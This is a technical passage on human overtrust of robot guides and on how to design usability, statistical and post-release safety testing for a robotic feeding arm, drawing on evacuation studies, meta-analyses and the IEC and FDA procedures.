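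According to the abstract of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. But Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two more stayed in the room. On that count, 26 of 28 followed the robot, which is still 93%.

People had some reason to follow the robot, because there was an exit at the back and they may have assumed that the robot had information about the fire. Overtrust was clearer in a smaller follow-up, in which the robot directed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two squeezed past the furniture, two stayed with the robot and two left the way they had come.

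The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some doubts the researchers raised about their own study. The volunteers, mostly students, may have realised they were in no danger. They may also have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought it was part of the study. A diner in a laboratory trial might let a robot's fork come too close for the same reasons.

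Later work confirms that people readily follow such robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during experiments with 112 unsuspecting people, and 95.28% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a virtual-reality repeat of an earlier physical evacuation. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust were close to those in the real building. Neither abstract mentions a robot that had already failed, so these studies support the finding that people generally follow such robots but do not directly replicate the most surprising part of the 2016 result.

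In the maze experiments, by contrast, people who no longer trusted a robot guide after it performed badly mostly stopped using it. Participants chose whether to use the robot in a virtual building, saw how it performed, and chose again for a second round. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot had performed badly. These participants were online and made their second choice calmly between rounds, while the people in the smoke had to decide at once, with the robot in front of them. That may explain the difference, although nobody has varied the time pressure while keeping everything else the same.

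Explanations can also make people more likely to follow a robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, which simulated an emergency where the robot's directions differed from the movement of the crowd. Following the robot helps only if its directions are right, so anyone testing an explanation should include cases where the robot is wrong.

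In the 2016 experiment, only errors during the emergency made people doubt the robot. A diner who saw the arm drop a carrot at lunch may therefore be no more watchful at dinner. The arm needs to show its fault when the diner has to act on it.

### What the meta-analyses add

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found that people with better situation awareness performed moderately better. This association may simply reflect skilled operators being better at both awareness and the task. The outcome was task performance, so the result doesn't show that better awareness prevents injuries.

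The evidence is weaker for making the machine easier to understand, which is the step a designer controls. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies for a 2023 thesis and could not conclude that making automation more transparent improves performance on average. Ten studies are few, and the average could hide a benefit that only some designs had.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reports more positive results from settings relevant to industry. It covers adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change. Workload fell reliably, performance and safety improved moderately, and trust developed in a healthier way when the system made its changes transparent. But adaptive automation changes who does the work as well as what people know, so better understanding may explain little of the improvement in safety.

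None of these analyses is specifically about robots that touch people. They make it plausible that understanding helps, but a manufacturer cannot cite them as evidence that a particular display prevents injuries.

### How many trials it takes

A manufacturer who wants to prove an improvement usually needs more trials than expected. Suppose people miss 20% of planted errors without a signal, and the designer hopes that the signal will reduce this to 10%. The usual formula for the number of trials in each group is

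$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 if the testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the signal has no effect. The value of $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The result is

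$$n=\frac{(1.96\times0.505+0.84\times0.5)^2}{0.1^2}\approx199$$

So the test needs 199 independent trials with the signal and 199 without it. With only 20 in each group, the most likely result would be 4 misses in one group and 2 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rare injuries are harder still. If a test of $n$ independent trials produces no injury, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

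$$p_{max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 150 bites without an injury, the true injury rate could therefore still be about 2%. For someone who eats three 50-bite meals a day, that would mean three injuries a day. To establish a rate below one in 100,000 bites, testers would need about 300,000 bites without an injury.

Both calculations assume independent trials, and repeated trials by one person are not independent. A diner with sharp eyesight who notices the lamp on the first bite will probably notice it on the next 149, which reveals nothing about a diner with poor sight. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

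$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. If ten diners each take 15 bites and $\rho$ is 0.2, the divisor is 3.8, and the 150 bites are worth about 39. The highest plausible injury rate then rises from 2% to about 7%. This correction is approximate, especially for rare events.

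With the same $\rho$ and ten trials per person, the comparison of two signals would need about 560 trials, or 56 people, in each group. Letting every participant try both signals usually reduces the number of people needed, because each person is compared with themselves. But it causes another problem with planted errors, because someone who has caught one will be looking out for the next.

### Usability evaluation of medical devices

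Medical device makers already have a procedure for much of this testing. Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering, they run formative evaluations during development to find and fix problems, and a summative evaluation at the end for evidence that people can use the finished design safely. In a summative evaluation, representative users carry out the tasks in which a mistake could injure someone. They work in realistic surroundings, with only the training real users would get and no help from the testers. A test of a feeding arm should therefore include carers and, as a separate group, people who cannot feed themselves, for whom engineers wearing wrist splints are a poor substitute.

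The testers record errors, near misses and hesitations, then ask each participant what they thought was happening. From the answers, they can tell whether someone misunderstood the machine or understood it but could not reach the switch, which are problems that need different remedies. They should also ask participants who succeeded, because some will have pressed the right button while misunderstanding what the machine was doing.

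For rehabilitation robots, the IEC requires that the summative evaluation of hazardous situations include situation awareness. However, in one worked example, where a therapist has to notice that a patient is no longer fit to continue, it accepts a formative evaluation because judging situation awareness is subjective. This is a weak point, since the patient's safety in that example depends entirely on what the therapist notices. Testers could make the check more objective by having an actor show agreed signs of distress and timing how long the therapist takes to stop the robot.

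In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of turning up at least once among 15 people, so a test of this size is good at finding common problems but not at proving that problems are rare. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. To compensate, the procedure requires the manufacturer to investigate the cause of every serious error, even if only one person made it.

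Testers need to take extra care when they deliberately cause faults near a person's face. To test a false start by a feeding arm, they can use an empty, soft spoon, program the arm to stop 20 cm from the mouth, and hold a second stop button. Participants should agree beforehand to a session that may include faults, without being told when. They should also take plenty of ordinary bites, because otherwise they will watch the arm far more closely than they would at home.

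### After release

Once people own a machine, they get faster at using it, find shortcuts and stop checking, so a test in the first week may not reflect how they use it in the third month.

In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe a way to track such changes at an industrial workstation. Before work starts, the engineers list where the worker and the robot should be during each task. Cameras then follow points on both bodies, such as the robot's elbow and shoulder joints, and software compares the actual positions with the list. The software also records contacts and any approach closer than 0.5 m that the task does not require. If workers keep appearing in unexpected places, the original risk assessment was wrong about how people would use the station.

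The maker of a feeding arm could do the same with less intrusive data. The log can record every stop, correction and change of setting, and every approach the arm makes without a clear signal. It can also count bites, so that the maker can distinguish ten stops in 200 bites from ten in 20,000. European law already requires makers of medical devices to monitor them in use.

A fall in corrections is the hardest result to interpret because it may mean that the software has improved or that the diner has given up correcting it. To find out which, the arm could occasionally ask after a bite whether it chose the right food. If corrections have fallen but the share of wrong choices has not changed, the diner is relying on the arm more than before without good reason.

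Home use also produces more bites than any laboratory study can. If 100 people each take 150 bites a day, they reach 300,000 in 20 days, though the total still comes from only 100 people. Minor injuries often go unreported, so the manufacturer should phone users as well as read the logs. A software update that changes how the arm moves makes some of what users have learned wrong, so the manufacturer should repeat the prediction test before releasing it.

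### A plan for the feeding arm

The following plan shows how to use these measures to make a decision. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own in writing before testing begins.

| Stage | What the testers do | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | Run 300 approaches to a dummy head with force sensors, with faults such as a lost camera image or a dead vibrating pad | No approach without a ready signal, and no force above the limit |
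| Prediction | Freeze the arm once for each of 59 diners when the fork has stopped short, and ask what it will do if they lean forward | At least 53 answer correctly |
| Correction | Plant one false start for each diner, with the soft spoon | All 59 press the switch or turn away in time |
| Needless stops | Count interruptions in 20 ordinary bites per diner | At most 5 diners interrupt more than 2 correct movements |
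| Supervised meals | Have each diner eat 50 bites at home beside a carer who can stop the arm | No injuries, and an explanation and remedy for every near miss |

The arm must pass each stage before the next begins, so nobody sits in front of an arm that has failed with the dummy. The test uses 59 diners because, if all of them respond in time, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of missed false starts is below 5%. Each diner contributes only one false start, so the trials are independent. If 53 of the 59 diners predict correctly, the testers can be 95% confident that more than 80% of such diners would answer correctly.

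If the arm fails a stage, the designer has to change it and test it with new people, because the first 59 now know about the false start. Repeating the test on an unchanged arm until it passes would make the result meaningless. If the failures occur mainly among diners with poor sight, the manufacturer can fix the signals for them or state that the arm is unsuitable for them, but should not let the other diners' success hide the problem. The testers may collect comfort and trust ratings, but these do not affect the decision.

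Even if the arm passes every test and causes no injuries in the 2,950 bites of the supervised meals, the true injury rate could still be about one in 1,000 bites, or one injury a week for somebody who eats every meal with the arm. This estimate makes the generous assumption that the bites are independent. The case for releasing the arm therefore has to rest mainly on the blunt fork, the force limit and the rule that the arm waits for a signal.

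Few manufacturers will easily find 59 suitable diners, given that the fullest recent study of a feeding robot had six. With 15 diners and no misses, up to 18% of false starts might still go uncorrected, so the designer should assume that the diner will not catch the fault and add a safeguard that will. The strict pass mark can also reject a good machine, because even if people miss only 1% of false starts, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 59 diners will miss one. Allowing one miss while keeping the same 5% limit would take 93 diners.
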